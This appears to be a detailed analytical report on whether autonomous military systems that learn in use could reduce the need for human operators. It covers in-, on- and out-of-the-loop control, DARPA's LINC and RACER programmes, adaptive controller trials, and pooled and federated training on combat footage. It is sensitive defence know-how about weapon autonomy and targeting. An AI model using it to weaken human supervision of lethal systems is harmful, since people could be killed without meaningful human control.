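# Could autonomous military systems that learn in the field gradually reduce reliance on human operators?

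## What is learning in the field, and what do operators do?

Autonomous military systems are aircraft, vehicles, vessels and weapons that do part of their work without constant human control. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), drew on a dataset of 381 systems, some in service and some still in development. Their automatic functions ranged from steering and target recognition to monitoring their own condition.

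People still launch autonomous military systems, monitor them, choose or approve their targets, and step in when something goes wrong. An operator is anyone who drives, directs, monitors or authorises a machine during a mission. Engineers have begun to build machines that change their behaviour in response to what they encounter in use. A machine that improves with use should need less help over time, and an armed force might then assign fewer people to it. Whether the remaining operators could still control the outcome is a separate question.

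### Autonomy and learning

Autonomy is the ability to act without further input. Learning is change that comes from experience. A machine can have either one alone.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, defines a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. The definition does not require learning, and weapons met it decades ago. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of CAPTOR, a mine that the US military fielded in 1979. Anchored in deep water, it used its own sonar, ignored surface ships, and would release a torpedo if it detected a hostile submarine. Operators had no further control over it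 once a crew had laid and activated it. Its rules were fixed, so it would have responded to a submarine the same way after a year as on the first day. A heat-seeking missile such as the AIM-9, in combat since 1958, steers itself to the target and explodes on arrival, and nothing that happens in flight improves the next missile.

SIPRI uses the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's definition of learning, in which a machine learns when it changes its structure, program or data in a way that improves its expected future performance. His example is a speech recogniser that gets better after hearing several samples of one person's voice, though it still does nothing until someone speaks to it.

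Programmers write conventional software rule by rule. With machine learning, they instead supply large numbers of examples, and the software extracts statistical patterns from them. If this training happens before deployment, developers can then freeze the model so that it does not learn in the field. A weapon with a frozen model can still be highly autonomous. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then dives on what it finds), in February 2025, and it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved. If those reports are right, the V2U is about as autonomous as a weapon gets, and a frozen model would be enough for all of these tasks.

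Field learning is any change to a machine's behaviour made from data gathered in use, whether during a mission or between missions. Unlike Nilsson's definition, this one doesn't require the change to be an improvement. SIPRI warned that a system whose learning algorithm stays active after deployment might learn something its makers never intended, and gave this as one reason why machine learning in weapons was still experimental in 2017. That account is now partly out of date, since Just Security describes onboard computer vision in the Ukrainian quadcopters that struck Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025. But the use of vision software doesn't show that the software was learning in flight.

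### Four kinds of change

Field learning takes four forms, which differ in where the change happens and how soon it takes effect. The times below are approximate, and the examples are illustrative.

| Change | Where | When | Example | Chance to check it before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control adjustment | On the machine | Within seconds | A drone with a chipped propeller alters its motor commands until it flies level | None |
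| Mid-mission retraining | On the machine | Minutes to hours | A recognition model revises itself on images of vehicles under unfamiliar camouflage | None, unless the mission pauses |
| Between-mission update | At the unit's base | Hours to days | Technicians retrain a navigation model on last night's flights | Yes, if the unit has the time and skill |
| Central release | At the developer or a military software centre | Weeks to months | Engineers pool data from many machines, train a new version and send it to all of them | Yes, with full test facilities |

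Control adjustment is done by a learning controller, software that turns commands into motion and revises its own model of the vehicle from sensor data. Control adjustment and mid-mission retraining are both online learning, meaning the model updates while the machine is operating, without a separate release step before its behaviour changes. Between-mission updates and central releases include that step, so someone has both the old and new versions and can test the new one or refuse to load it.

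The effect of a learned change matters at least as much as its speed. An operator might never notice a controller adjusting how a drone flies to compensate for a chipped propeller. But a recognition model that retrains on new images may change what the drone treats as a tank, and an operator would have good reason to want a veto over that change.

Field learning overlaps with older practice. CNAS describes autonomous weapons that compare what their sensors detect with a library of approved targets and attack only targets in it. If a technician adds a signature that the unit's own sensors recorded last week, the weapon behaves differently because of data from use. This counts as field learning, though Nilsson left adding database records to other disciplines. American policy already provides for these slower changes. The Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that a weapon's autonomy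 algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and further testing when the system changes.

### What people do during a mission

Imagine a small crew who send a drone to find and strike an artillery gun in woodland some twenty kilometres away.

Operators launch the weapon, which includes loading the search area, setting a time limit and switching on the automatic functions they plan to use. They also steer it, by hand or by correcting a route that an autopilot follows. How much they steer varies widely between weapons. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, and gave up control only at the final dive. The Spiderweb quadcopters could adjust their own flight path after losing the pilot's radio signal.

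Throughout, somebody monitors the video, battery, radio link and map, because a person who has lost track of the drone cannot sensibly direct it. The crew then pick the target, and software may do much of the preparation. CNAS lists the functions that the American armed forces have automated along the "detect-to-engage" sequence, the steps that end in an attack: acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, drawing an operator's attention to them, ranking them, timing the shot, and guiding the weapon in its final approach. A crew member still has to decide whether the shape under the trees is the gun, and whether it is the one to attack. Authorising force is a separate decision, which somebody else may make. A commander who knows of a friendly patrol near the gun may refuse.

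The crew must also be able to call off the drone's dive, for example if a farm vehicle pulls up beside the gun. If the link drops, wind drives the drone off course or smoke blocks the camera's view, they must recover the mission by taking the controls, choosing another route or bringing the drone home. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended, the Department of Defense requires it to end the engagement or get more input from an operator.

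Needing an operator's help can keep a weapon out of service. LOCAAS, an American munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack whatever matched its target library. It passed its tests, but defence leaders judged the risk of a wrong attack too high, and the armed forces never fielded it. CNAS notes that a data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

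An intervention is an operator's correction, takeover, refusal or stop during a mission. A low number of interventions can mean that the machine works well on its own, but it can also mean that nobody was watching closely enough to intervene, or that the machine did nothing on its own. For example, a drone that a pilot flies by hand from launch to impact produces no takeovers, because the pilot is already in control.

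### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy usually describe a person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a step, then waits for a person's approval to continue, as a drone might after finding a gun. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds by itself while a person supervises and can abort. With a human out of the loop, it proceeds and nobody can intervene.

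Just Security matches two of these positions to categories in American policy. A human in the loop corresponds roughly to a semi-autonomous weapon, which may engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A human on the loop is closest to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the V2U works as reported, the human is out of the loop.

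The labels describe one function at a given moment better than they describe a whole machine. A homing missile has a person in the loop until launch and nobody afterwards. The Patriot air defence system and the Aegis combat system on American warships have automatic modes for raids too large for a crew to handle. Both can revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

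SIPRI concluded that people should discuss autonomy function by function. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, make finer distinctions among weapons, separating software that takes over only for the "last mile" to a target, for instance after a drone has lost contact with its operator, from systems that are autonomous throughout an engagement and from swarms acting in concert. They argue that an objection to one type of system will not always apply to another. The same caution applies to claims about staffing, because a drone that flies only the last few hundred metres on its own saves its crew very little work.

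A new doctrine can also move an operator from in the loop to on the loop without the software learning anything. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that revised American targeting doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

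### Labour, decisions and recovery

Reliance is how much a mission depends on people for labour, decisions and recovery. Labour is the hours spent steering, watching and handling. Decisions are judgements about whether to attack and what to attack. Recovery is rescuing a mission that has gone wrong. Reliance can fall in one of these areas while staying the same in another.

Anduril says the Altius reduces labour by letting a single operator control a team of drones, but that operator still decides on each strike. A Patriot battery in automatic mode mainly reduces the decisions people make, not their labour. It selects and engages incoming missiles without human approval, while the crew stay at their consoles, ready to take back control. CAPTOR needed almost no human involvement once it was active. This was possible because its surroundings were so simple. There were no civilian objects at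 that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and avoided them. Much of the human work had moved to the planning beforehand.

Learning could affect the three parts of an operator's job differently. A drone that learns to adjust its controls in gusty wind needs fewer corrections from its pilot, and it may survive damage that would otherwise have required a rescue. That learning does not make it better at determining whether a gun under the trees is the right target.

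*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes the human role as moving from control to command as robots become more autonomous. A person in command sets the intent, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves the execution to subordinates, whether human or machine. People would then make fewer decisions, each covering more. Counting decisions would suggest that reliance on people had fallen, even though each remaining decision mattered more.

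### The claim as a chain

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) describes weapons in development that remove or reduce the human role, with the goal of taking people off the battlefield en masse. It cites Replicator, a Pentagon programme for swarms of AI-based weapons. This is a claim about where autonomy is heading, and it could be true even if no machine ever learned anything in the field. The claim about learning is narrower. It has five links:

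1. Machines learn from use.
2. Learning cuts interventions.
3. Fewer interventions lead to fewer operators per machine.
4. Thinner staffing weakens supervision, meaning a person's ability to know what a machine is doing, judge it and change the outcome in time.
5. The change is hard to reverse.

Each step from learning in the field to needing fewer operators can fail even if the earlier steps succeed. Machines might learn a lot about flying while most interventions concern something else. A commander who refuses a strike because a patrol is nearby will refuse it however well the drone flies. Interventions might become rare without crews shrinking, because the unit uses the time saved for harder missions or because someone must be on hand for the one flight in fifty that goes badly. An armed force might also keep all its operators and buy more machines, which would raise the number of machines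 per operator without cutting any jobs.

The number of operators per machine can fall because developers shipped a better frozen model, doctrine changed, or money ran short. A fall in staffing is evidence that field learning reduces reliance on operators only if field learning caused the fall.

Having fewer operators does not necessarily weaken supervision. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with no shortage of crew, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. CNAS attributes this to the cognitive overload of commanders who were facing aircraft and gunboats at once, and suggests that better automatic processing of the data might have prevented it. A smaller crew could supervise better than a large one if automation takes away work that was crowding out judgement, but will supervise worse if it takes away the work through which operators kept track of the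 machine. The number of operators is therefore not enough to tell whether supervision has improved.

Software changes are quicker to reverse than staffing changes. A unit that dislikes a new release can reload the old one if it kept a copy. Operators whom the service has retrained or dismissed take longer to bring back, and their replacements need instruction, practice flights and somebody experienced to learn from.

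## How does a controller adapt to conditions its designers did not foresee?

A controller turns an instruction such as "turn left at 30 degrees per second" into motor commands. It needs a model of the vehicle, a set of equations that give the motion each command will produce. Engineers normally write the model and fix it before the vehicle enters service. A burst tyre, a radar dish bolted to the roof or a patch of loose gravel can change how the vehicle responds, and the controller then issues the wrong commands. The driver must notice the change and compensate, for instance by steering more sharply.

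A learning controller does some of this compensating by revising the model as the vehicle moves. This is control adjustment, the fastest kind of field learning. Trials of it directly test the first link in the chain, that machines learn from use.

### The adaptation loop

The controller repeats five steps many times a second:

1. **Predict.** It uses its current model to calculate how the vehicle should move in response to the latest command.
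2. **Measure the error.** Sensors record how the vehicle actually moved, and the controller subtracts the prediction.
3. **Update the model.** It adjusts the model so that the same prediction would have come out closer.
4. **Recompute the command.** It uses the revised model to find the command that should produce the motion the driver wants.
5. **Respect the limits.** It cuts the command back to what the motors can deliver and the vehicle can safely do. Some designs add run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor that overrides the controller when it is about to leave set limits.

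Engineers rarely discard what they already know about a vehicle. They can keep their own model and have the controller learn only a correction to it. Lupu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *MAGIC-VFM*, write this, in slightly simplified form, as:

ẋ = f(x, u) + d

Here x is the vehicle's state (for the tracked robot, its forward speed and turn rate), ẋ is how fast that state is changing, u is the command, f is the known model, and d is everything the known model misses. No sensor measures d directly, but the controller can calculate it by subtracting the model's prediction, f(x, u), from the ẋ supplied by the sensors. This difference is the error the controller learns from.

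The learned correction takes the form d ≈ Φ(x, E) θ u. Φ is a neural network that the team trained beforehand. It takes in the robot's state, x, and a numerical summary of the ground in front of the camera, E. θ is a short list of numbers, four for the tracked robot, which the controller changes as the robot drives. The correction scales with the command u because a slipping track delivers a fraction of the commanded speed, so the shortfall grows with the command.

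Three influences change θ on each cycle. One reduces the gap between predicted and measured motion, another reduces the gap between measured motion and the motion the driver wants, and the third lets old estimates fade so that the controller can follow a change in the ground. Lupu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the errors shrink quickly to within a fixed bound, but not that they reach zero.

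### A robot with a slipping track

Suppose the driver of a small tracked robot wants it to turn at 30 degrees per second, but one track is slipping, so the robot turns at only 0.6 times the commanded rate. The controller keeps an estimate of this ratio, called the gain, which starts at 1. Each cycle, it divides the measured rate by the commanded rate and moves its estimate halfway towards the result. It then divides the desired rate by the new estimate to get the next command.

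| Cycle | Estimated gain | Command (degrees per second) | Measured turn (degrees per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 30.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 42.9 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 46.2 | 27.7 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 48.0 | 28.8 |

The estimate approaches 0.6 and the command approaches 50, which gives the 30 degrees per second the driver wanted. In the equation, the learned correction is −0.4 times the command. The controller adjusts only halfway each time because a single reading might come from a bump or a faulty sensor. Lupu and colleagues ran their controller at 20 cycles per second, a rate at which five cycles take a quarter of a second. A real robot would need longer because it has inertia and noisy sensors.

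If the motors saturate, or reach their maximum output, at a command of 60, the robot can turn no faster than 36 degrees per second. A driver's request for 45 would require a command of 75, and further learning cannot make that possible. If the track suddenly grips again, the controller will still command 50 to get 30, so the robot will turn too fast until the controller corrects its estimate.

The robot handles almost normally up to 36 degrees per second, and the driver may not know that a track is slipping. Above that rate, the robot stops responding as expected.

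### What DARPA asked for

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, began a programme on such controllers in 2021. Its call for proposals, *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), asked for software that would compare a vehicle's behaviour with a learned model, work out whether any difference threatened stability, and update the control law (the rule that turns measurements into commands) if it did. DARPA did not aim to train the software in advance for every kind of damage, since nobody can list the changes beforehand. The programme's summary page, DARPA's *LINC*, gives a practical reason for the work. Modifying a system through procurement can take months or years, and until then the operator has to cope with the damage.

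DARPA planned three phases over 48 months, with up to $24 million for the teams developing the controllers. Phase 0 would last 18 months and use the GVR-BOT, a small tracked robot based on the iRobot PackBot. Testers would simulate damage and field modifications with lopsided loads, altered motor response, disabled sensors and a water tank that could drain during a run. The next two phases would last 15 months each. Phase 1 would use something like an electric pick-up truck, with a human sending commands by radio, and Phase 2 would use a militarily relevant system at realistic speeds. DARPA intended to judge the first exercises by the time each robot took and the number of upsets or failures. These measures could show better control, but not whether the robot needed fewer people.

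The plan also addressed drivers who don't know that a track is slipping. A second group of teams, starting in Phase 1, would build displays to show the operator that the vehicle had changed, what it could still do, and which actions were safe. A display might show, for instance, that turning the steering wheel 90 degrees would still produce a controllable turn. DARPA argued that ordinary diagnostic displays help people repair a machine but leave the driver to work out what a fault means for steering. It also warned that operators lose confidence in guidance that keeps changing without explanation.

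By March 2024, teams had tested phone-sized controllers on Army robots at Sandia National Laboratories, according to DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024). In one run, after high winds had damaged a robot's treads, the robot positioned its body like a sail and used the wind to help it up a slope. Peraton (2025), a contractor in the programme, reports similar behaviour from a robot that could not turn because of a damaged tread. The research teams welcomed this unexpected behaviour, but nobody had tested it beforehand.

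The programme later expanded to include boats and cranes. In June 2025, Peraton's controller steadied a crane on a moving platform while it lowered a dummy missile into a silo, simulating resupply between ships in heavy seas. The company says the controller exceeded every target for the exercise.

### How much control does the learning restore?

A team at Imperial College London, which also tested its system in LINC, has published unusually detailed results. *Getting robots back on track by reconstituting control in unexpected situations* (Allard, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAIR (Fast Learning-based Adaptation for Immediate Recovery), which sits between the driver and the robot's original controller. FLAIR predicts how a damaged robot would respond to the driver's command, then sends the controller a different command that should produce the motion the driver intended.

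Its model has two layers. The first estimates the fraction of its commanded speed that each track delivers. When a robot turns on the spot, its tracks run at equal speeds in opposite directions. If the left track delivers only 20% of its speed, the turn rate falls to (1 + 0.2)/2, or 0.6, of the commanded rate, as in the example above. The robot also creeps away from the spot, because the right track moves faster than the left. A controller that learned a single number for turning would correct the turn rate but not the creep, whereas a model with a number for each track can represent both.

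The second layer handles faults that affect only some commands, such as a track that loses its grip above a certain speed. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth function to a small number of data points and estimates how uncertain the fit is. FLAIR predicts the result of 10,201 combinations of forward speed and turn rate, all within fixed limits, and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to what the driver asked for.

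Updating the model takes 122 to 225 milliseconds of computation on the robot's own computer, depending on the course. After an abrupt change, FLAIR also needs a few seconds of driving to gather new data.

The team ran 740 trials with a tracked robot, about 19 hours of driving, with 20 runs for each method on each course. They simulated damage and wind by reducing the speed of one track, and added natural difficulties such as a slippery wooden ramp. An automatic driver replaced the human driver so that fatigue and experience would not affect the results. The main measure was tracking error, the gap between the motion the driver commanded and the robot's actual motion. The table gives the median increase in tracking error compared with an unperturbed robot.

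| Method | Chicane, constant damage | Chicane, changing damage | Slippery ramp | Simulated wind | Ramp with obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39.6% | 39.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 36.8% |
| FLAIR | 7.5% | 17.1% | −0.3% | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Linear quadratic regulator, a standard optimal controller | 14.2% | 24.6% | 15.1% | 20.6% | 23.1% |
| L1 adaptive control, an established adaptive method | 7.4% | 30.3% | 22.4% | 33.8% | 25.6% |

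Across the five courses, FLAIR removed a median of 74.4% of the extra error. Its lead over the older methods depended on the fault. On the chicane, L1 adaptive control did just as well when the damage stayed constant but fell behind when the damage changed. *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports a similar result from a boat trial. With the left thruster cut to half its commanded output, the average heading error was 27.7 degrees for a basic controller and 17.6 for an adaptive one, but a better-designed controller with fixed settings had an error of 17.5. Good conventional engineering may therefore be enough for a single steady fault.

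The FLAIR trials also tested the method under favorable conditions. The experimenters simulated damage by scaling the speed of a track, and the first layer of the model assumes that damage takes exactly this form. Allard and colleagues say that forces unrelated to the tracks, such as a sideways push, are outside the scope of this version, although the LINC exercises did include some other kinds of disturbance. An engineer also had to choose in advance which feature of the robot's situation mattered, such as the direction it was facing in the wind, and the robot then learned the size and shape of the effect.

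Some of the benefit of an adaptive system can come from training before the mission. Lupu and colleagues trained their network on data from driving a GVR-BOT up and down slopes at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for 20 minutes, then ran each of two controllers five times. Both controllers adapted online, but only one used the trained network and the camera. Its average position error was 6.1 centimetres, 53% lower than the other's 13.0. The 53% therefore measures the benefit of knowing the terrain beforehand. The two did about equally well on flagstones, and the difference appeared on a looser slope where the soil slid downhill.

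### Helping a human at the helm

FLAIR's trials had no human driver, so they cannot show how much work it would save a driver. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did involve people in tests of their LINC system, FALCON. It recalculates a vehicle's safe operating limits in real time and passes guidance to the operator, according to Aurora Flight Sciences' *Aurora Develops Adaptive Control Architecture for Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2023). The team began with boats 1.5 metres long, and Aurora Flight Sciences (2024) announced a move to a 5-metre boat, with four demonstrations planned about six months apart.

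In late 2025 the team used one boat of each size to simulate resupply at sea, where two vessels must hold a steady position relative to each other. They introduced hazards such as wind, a failed thruster and simulated Venturi effects, the forces that arise when water speeds up between two hulls. An operator controlled the boat in one of three modes. In manual mode, the operator steered without AI. In AI-assisted mode, the operator steered while software compensated for the hazards. In AI-guided mode, the operator set the desired speed and position, and the software steered.

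| Mode | Time in the safe zone | Reduction in recovery time compared with manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 63% | – |
| AI-assisted | 82% | 34% |
| AI-guided | 94% | 61% |

The safe-zone figures and the 61% come from Aurora Flight Sciences. The 34% appears in a report by Unmanned Systems Technology, a trade publication, but not in Aurora's announcement. Neither source gives the number of operators or runs, or how much the results varied. If only one or two people took part, their skill with a remote-controlled boat could explain much of the manual score.

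The published comparison also doesn't separate learning from ordinary automation, since an autopilot that never learned anything might hold position better than a person with a joystick. The most relevant evidence is thin. In Tech Briefs' *LINCing on the Charles River for AI-Enabled Safety Control Tests*, a video of LINC trials in Boston, a speaker describes a two-boat exercise in which the LINC controller recovered from several disturbances at once and the baseline controller could not. According to the same video, a thruster wore out unexpectedly during the tests, so unforeseen faults do occur.

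All three of Aurora's modes kept an operator, but the operator's work changed from constant steering to choosing a speed and position. Other teams also designed their systems to assist operators. Saab, which worked on a LINC boat controller with Purdue University, says it wants to reduce the operator's workload so the operator can concentrate on the mission. Ntumba's *New AI method helps human operators regain control of vehicles*, Imperial's own account of FLAIR, describes the system as an assistance layer and contrasts this with full autonomy.

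DARPA specified from the start that LINC's operator could be a person or an autonomous controller. A module that makes a damaged boat respond normally to a joystick would also make it respond normally to navigation software, so an armed force could later replace the person with software without changing the module.

### Retraining for new ground

From 2021, another DARPA programme, Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), developed software that lets vehicles cross rough country without GPS or a prepared map. Such a vehicle must judge from its sensors whether the ground ahead is passable, including ground hidden beyond the next rise.

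In DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), programme manager Stuart Young says that retraining a model for a new environment used to take weeks and now takes a day. This is field learning if the data come from vehicles in use, but it is not online learning, because someone has to train the new version and load it. DARPA does not say who would do that work. It would be a between-mission update if a unit did it at its own base, and a fast central release if the developer did.

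Young's claim is about the speed of retraining, and DARPA published no comparison of how well a vehicle drives before and after the day of retraining. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* repeats the claim without adding test results. Soldiers did use the vehicles in the programme's final trials. In October 2025 an Army engineer brigade used a heavy RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. The following month, soldiers from the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment sent smaller RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a live exercise.

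DARPA says that the vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention and freed soldiers for other tasks. This is stronger evidence that autonomy can reduce staffing than anything from LINC, because nobody was steering. But the result reflects the whole autonomy system, most of which engineers trained before the exercise. DARPA does not report how often the vehicles would have needed help without the rapid retraining.

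### Data, forgetting and exploration

A controller can learn only from what the vehicle does. If a robot drives straight for ten minutes, it collects thousands of readings but almost no information about turning. A simple memory that drops the oldest data would make this worse, because straight-line readings would replace the few readings from turns. FLAIR divides its memory into cells for different kinds of command, so that data from rare manoeuvres is kept for longer. It also sets aside readings that differ sharply from their neighbours instead of deleting them at once, because the first sign of new damage looks much like a sensor error.

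Bad sensor readings are a serious problem for any such system. Allard and colleagues say that FLAIR will fail if its sensors fail completely or if something like a magnetic field distorts their readings. DARPA similarly warned that in an older form of adaptive control, a faulty sensor can lead to adjustments that damage the vehicle. In both cases the controller would be correcting for a fault that the vehicle does not have.

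Forgetting is partly useful, because a controller that has adjusted to gravel must drop the adjustment when it reaches concrete. When FLAIR's predictions and measurements differ by more than a set threshold, it empties its memory and starts again. A robot that crosses the same patch of gravel every day would therefore have to relearn it each time. Retraining a neural network carries a different risk, called catastrophic forgetting. A driving model retrained only on desert data may get worse in forests, so engineers need to keep old data and test on old terrain. Lupu and colleagues largely avoid this by freezing their network during a mission and changing only four numbers, which also limits how much the robot can learn.

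FLAIR is designed to make a damaged robot behave like an undamaged one. The robot does not become more capable with each mission, and after a reset it loses what it learned about the previous fault. Such a system could reduce the number of rescues at any given time, but it would not by itself steadily reduce the need for operators over time.

Exploration is also dangerous, because reinforcement learning software tries different actions and favours those that earn a higher score, so it has to try some bad ones. Allard and colleagues tested a version that learned during the run, but had to stop it before it completed the chicane because the robot was behaving unsafely. They did not try it on the ramp, wind or obstacle courses because they could not keep the robot safe on flat ground. Ntumba attributes the failure largely to the small amount of data available in live operation. A boat alongside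 a supply ship might not survive the few bad actions that a small robot can survive on a test course. FLAIR avoids much of the danger by learning from the commands its driver is already giving.

### Aims and targets

These systems learn how a vehicle moves and what the ground is like, but they do not learn what goals to pursue. FLAIR uses a learned model of how the robot responds in its current situation to adjust the command, so that the predicted motion is as close as possible to what the driver wants. Learning changes the model and therefore the command, but the driver still chooses the desired motion. In the boat tests an operator set the position to hold, and in the RACER exercise soldiers assigned the reconnaissance mission.

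The same method would be harder to apply to identifying targets, because a learning system needs correct answers, called labels, to compare with its own. Labels for vehicle control are easy to get, since sensors measure what the vehicle did a fraction of a second after each command. But if a drone classifies a shape under the trees as an artillery gun, none of its sensors will show a moment later whether it was right, and an attack may destroy the evidence. The drone could train on its own classifications, but a confident mistake would then become a training example and make the same mistake more likely.

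Reliable labels for targets have to come mainly from people, such as an analyst who studies the images afterwards or an operator who corrects the drone during the mission. Checking a label takes time, especially when the object is camouflaged and nobody can walk up to it. Somebody would therefore normally have to identify the object before the drone could change what it classifies as a gun.

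## How does what one machine learns reach the others?

Fleet learning means passing what some machines have recorded or learned to others. For example, when an analyst labels an image of a camouflaged gun, the label can improve every machine that later receives a model trained on it. This matters for staffing because the work would grow with the fleet if crews had to teach each drone separately, whereas a shared correction takes no more work for a thousand drones than for one.

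Some lessons should stay on the machine that learned them. If a robot learns to adjust for its own slipping track, copying that adjustment to an undamaged robot would make it turn too fast. Other lessons, such as what a new rocket launcher looks like from above, are worth sharing, and armed forces have three ways to share them. They can gather recordings in one place and train a new model on all of them. They can train copies of a model at several sites and combine the changes, leaving the recordings where they are. Or one unit can train a model and give the finished file to the others.

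### Pooling recorded data

Ukraine has built its system around pooled footage. The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage* reports that in January 2026 the country's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a plan to let allies train software on Ukrainian combat data. A platform for this existed by 12 March. Fedorov said it offered millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

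In August, Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform holding images of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that systems trained on the data analyse over 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. The percentage is hard to interpret because nobody can easily count the targets that everyone missed. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies will be able to train on the data, but only inside Ukraine's protected system.

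Russia says it is doing something similar. *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that more than 40 organisations have joined a defence ministry platform that gives drone developers access to combat data.

Through pooling, video from a one-way drone can improve the models on later drones. The drone carries a frozen model and sends video to its crew until it hits the target, so the recording survives on the ground. An analyst marks the vehicles in it, engineers add the images to the training set, and later drones leave the factory with the improved model. This is a central release, and it needs no learning software on the drone.

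The recordings are a biased sample of the war, though. Video stops when jamming cuts the radio link, so the flights on which a drone most needs to recognise targets by itself may leave the least footage. The drone's own video also ends at impact, so another drone may have to film what it hit.

Someone must also annotate the images. If an analyst needed ten seconds per image, a million images would take about 2,800 hours. A count of operators would not include these analysts, since they work away from the mission. Pooling could therefore reduce the labour each flight needs while adding labour elsewhere.

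### Averaging what several sites have learned

Federated learning leaves the recordings where units collected them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues developed the standard method at Google for phones, whose photos and messages are private (*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, 2016). A server sends the current model to multiple sites. Each site trains the model on its own data and returns the new parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The server averages them and sends out the result for another round.

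The average gives each site a weight equal to its share of the data:

w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the value of one parameter after training at site k, nₖ is the number of images at that site, n is the total number of images, and w is the new shared value. The server repeats the calculation for every parameter in the model.

Suppose three sites hold 100, 300 and 600 images, and training leaves one parameter at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. The shared value is:

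(0.1 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.5

An unweighted average would be 0.4, so the largest site has pulled the result towards its own value.

Suppose that only the smallest site has seen a new rocket launcher, and that training on those images moves its parameter from 0.2 to 0.8. The shared value rises from 0.50 to 0.56, so only a tenth of the change reaches the other sites. The same change at the largest site would have raised the shared value by 0.36. In later rounds, training at the two sites with no images of the launcher may move the parameter back. The formula weights each site by its number of images, regardless of their importance, so a hundred pictures of a new threat count the same as a hundred pictures of familiar trucks.

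The server could give the small site more weight, or the site could release its launcher images for everyone to train on. Both remedies depend on somebody noticing that the launcher matters.

Dilution may be milder in a real network, which spreads what it has learned over many parameters. van der Spek, van Rooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Federated object detection for defence and security applications*, tested this with playing cards at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They divided the images between two sites, then removed two symbols from one site's images and two different symbols from the other's. The shared model learned all four. On three of them it did at least as well as the site that had the images. On the fourth it scored 0.63, compared with that site's 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team traced the lower score to confusion with another symbol, which that site had never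 seen. With only two sites, each contributed heavily to the average, so the test does not show what would happen to a site with a tenth of the data.

A small site can still gain a lot from the others. In another of the team's tests, on spotting small drones in video, one site had 2,500 examples and the other had 20,000. Sharing raised the small site's score from 0.39 to 0.51, while the large site's fell from 0.61 to 0.59.

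Averaging also requires a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each on 600 examples. The average of the two performed better than either network when both had started from the same random values, but it performed badly when they had started from different ones. Two allies that have designed their models separately therefore cannot just average them.

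### A test on military images

The best recent figures for military targets come from Sherpa.ai, a company testing its own platform. In *Federated Learning for Object Detection*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues (2026) divided a public set of drone images unevenly among four sites and trained detection models small enough to run on a drone. They compared training at a single site, federated training, and training on all the images in one place. The table gives results for their best model. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms.

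| Target | One site alone | Federated | All images pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven classes | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Artillery | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
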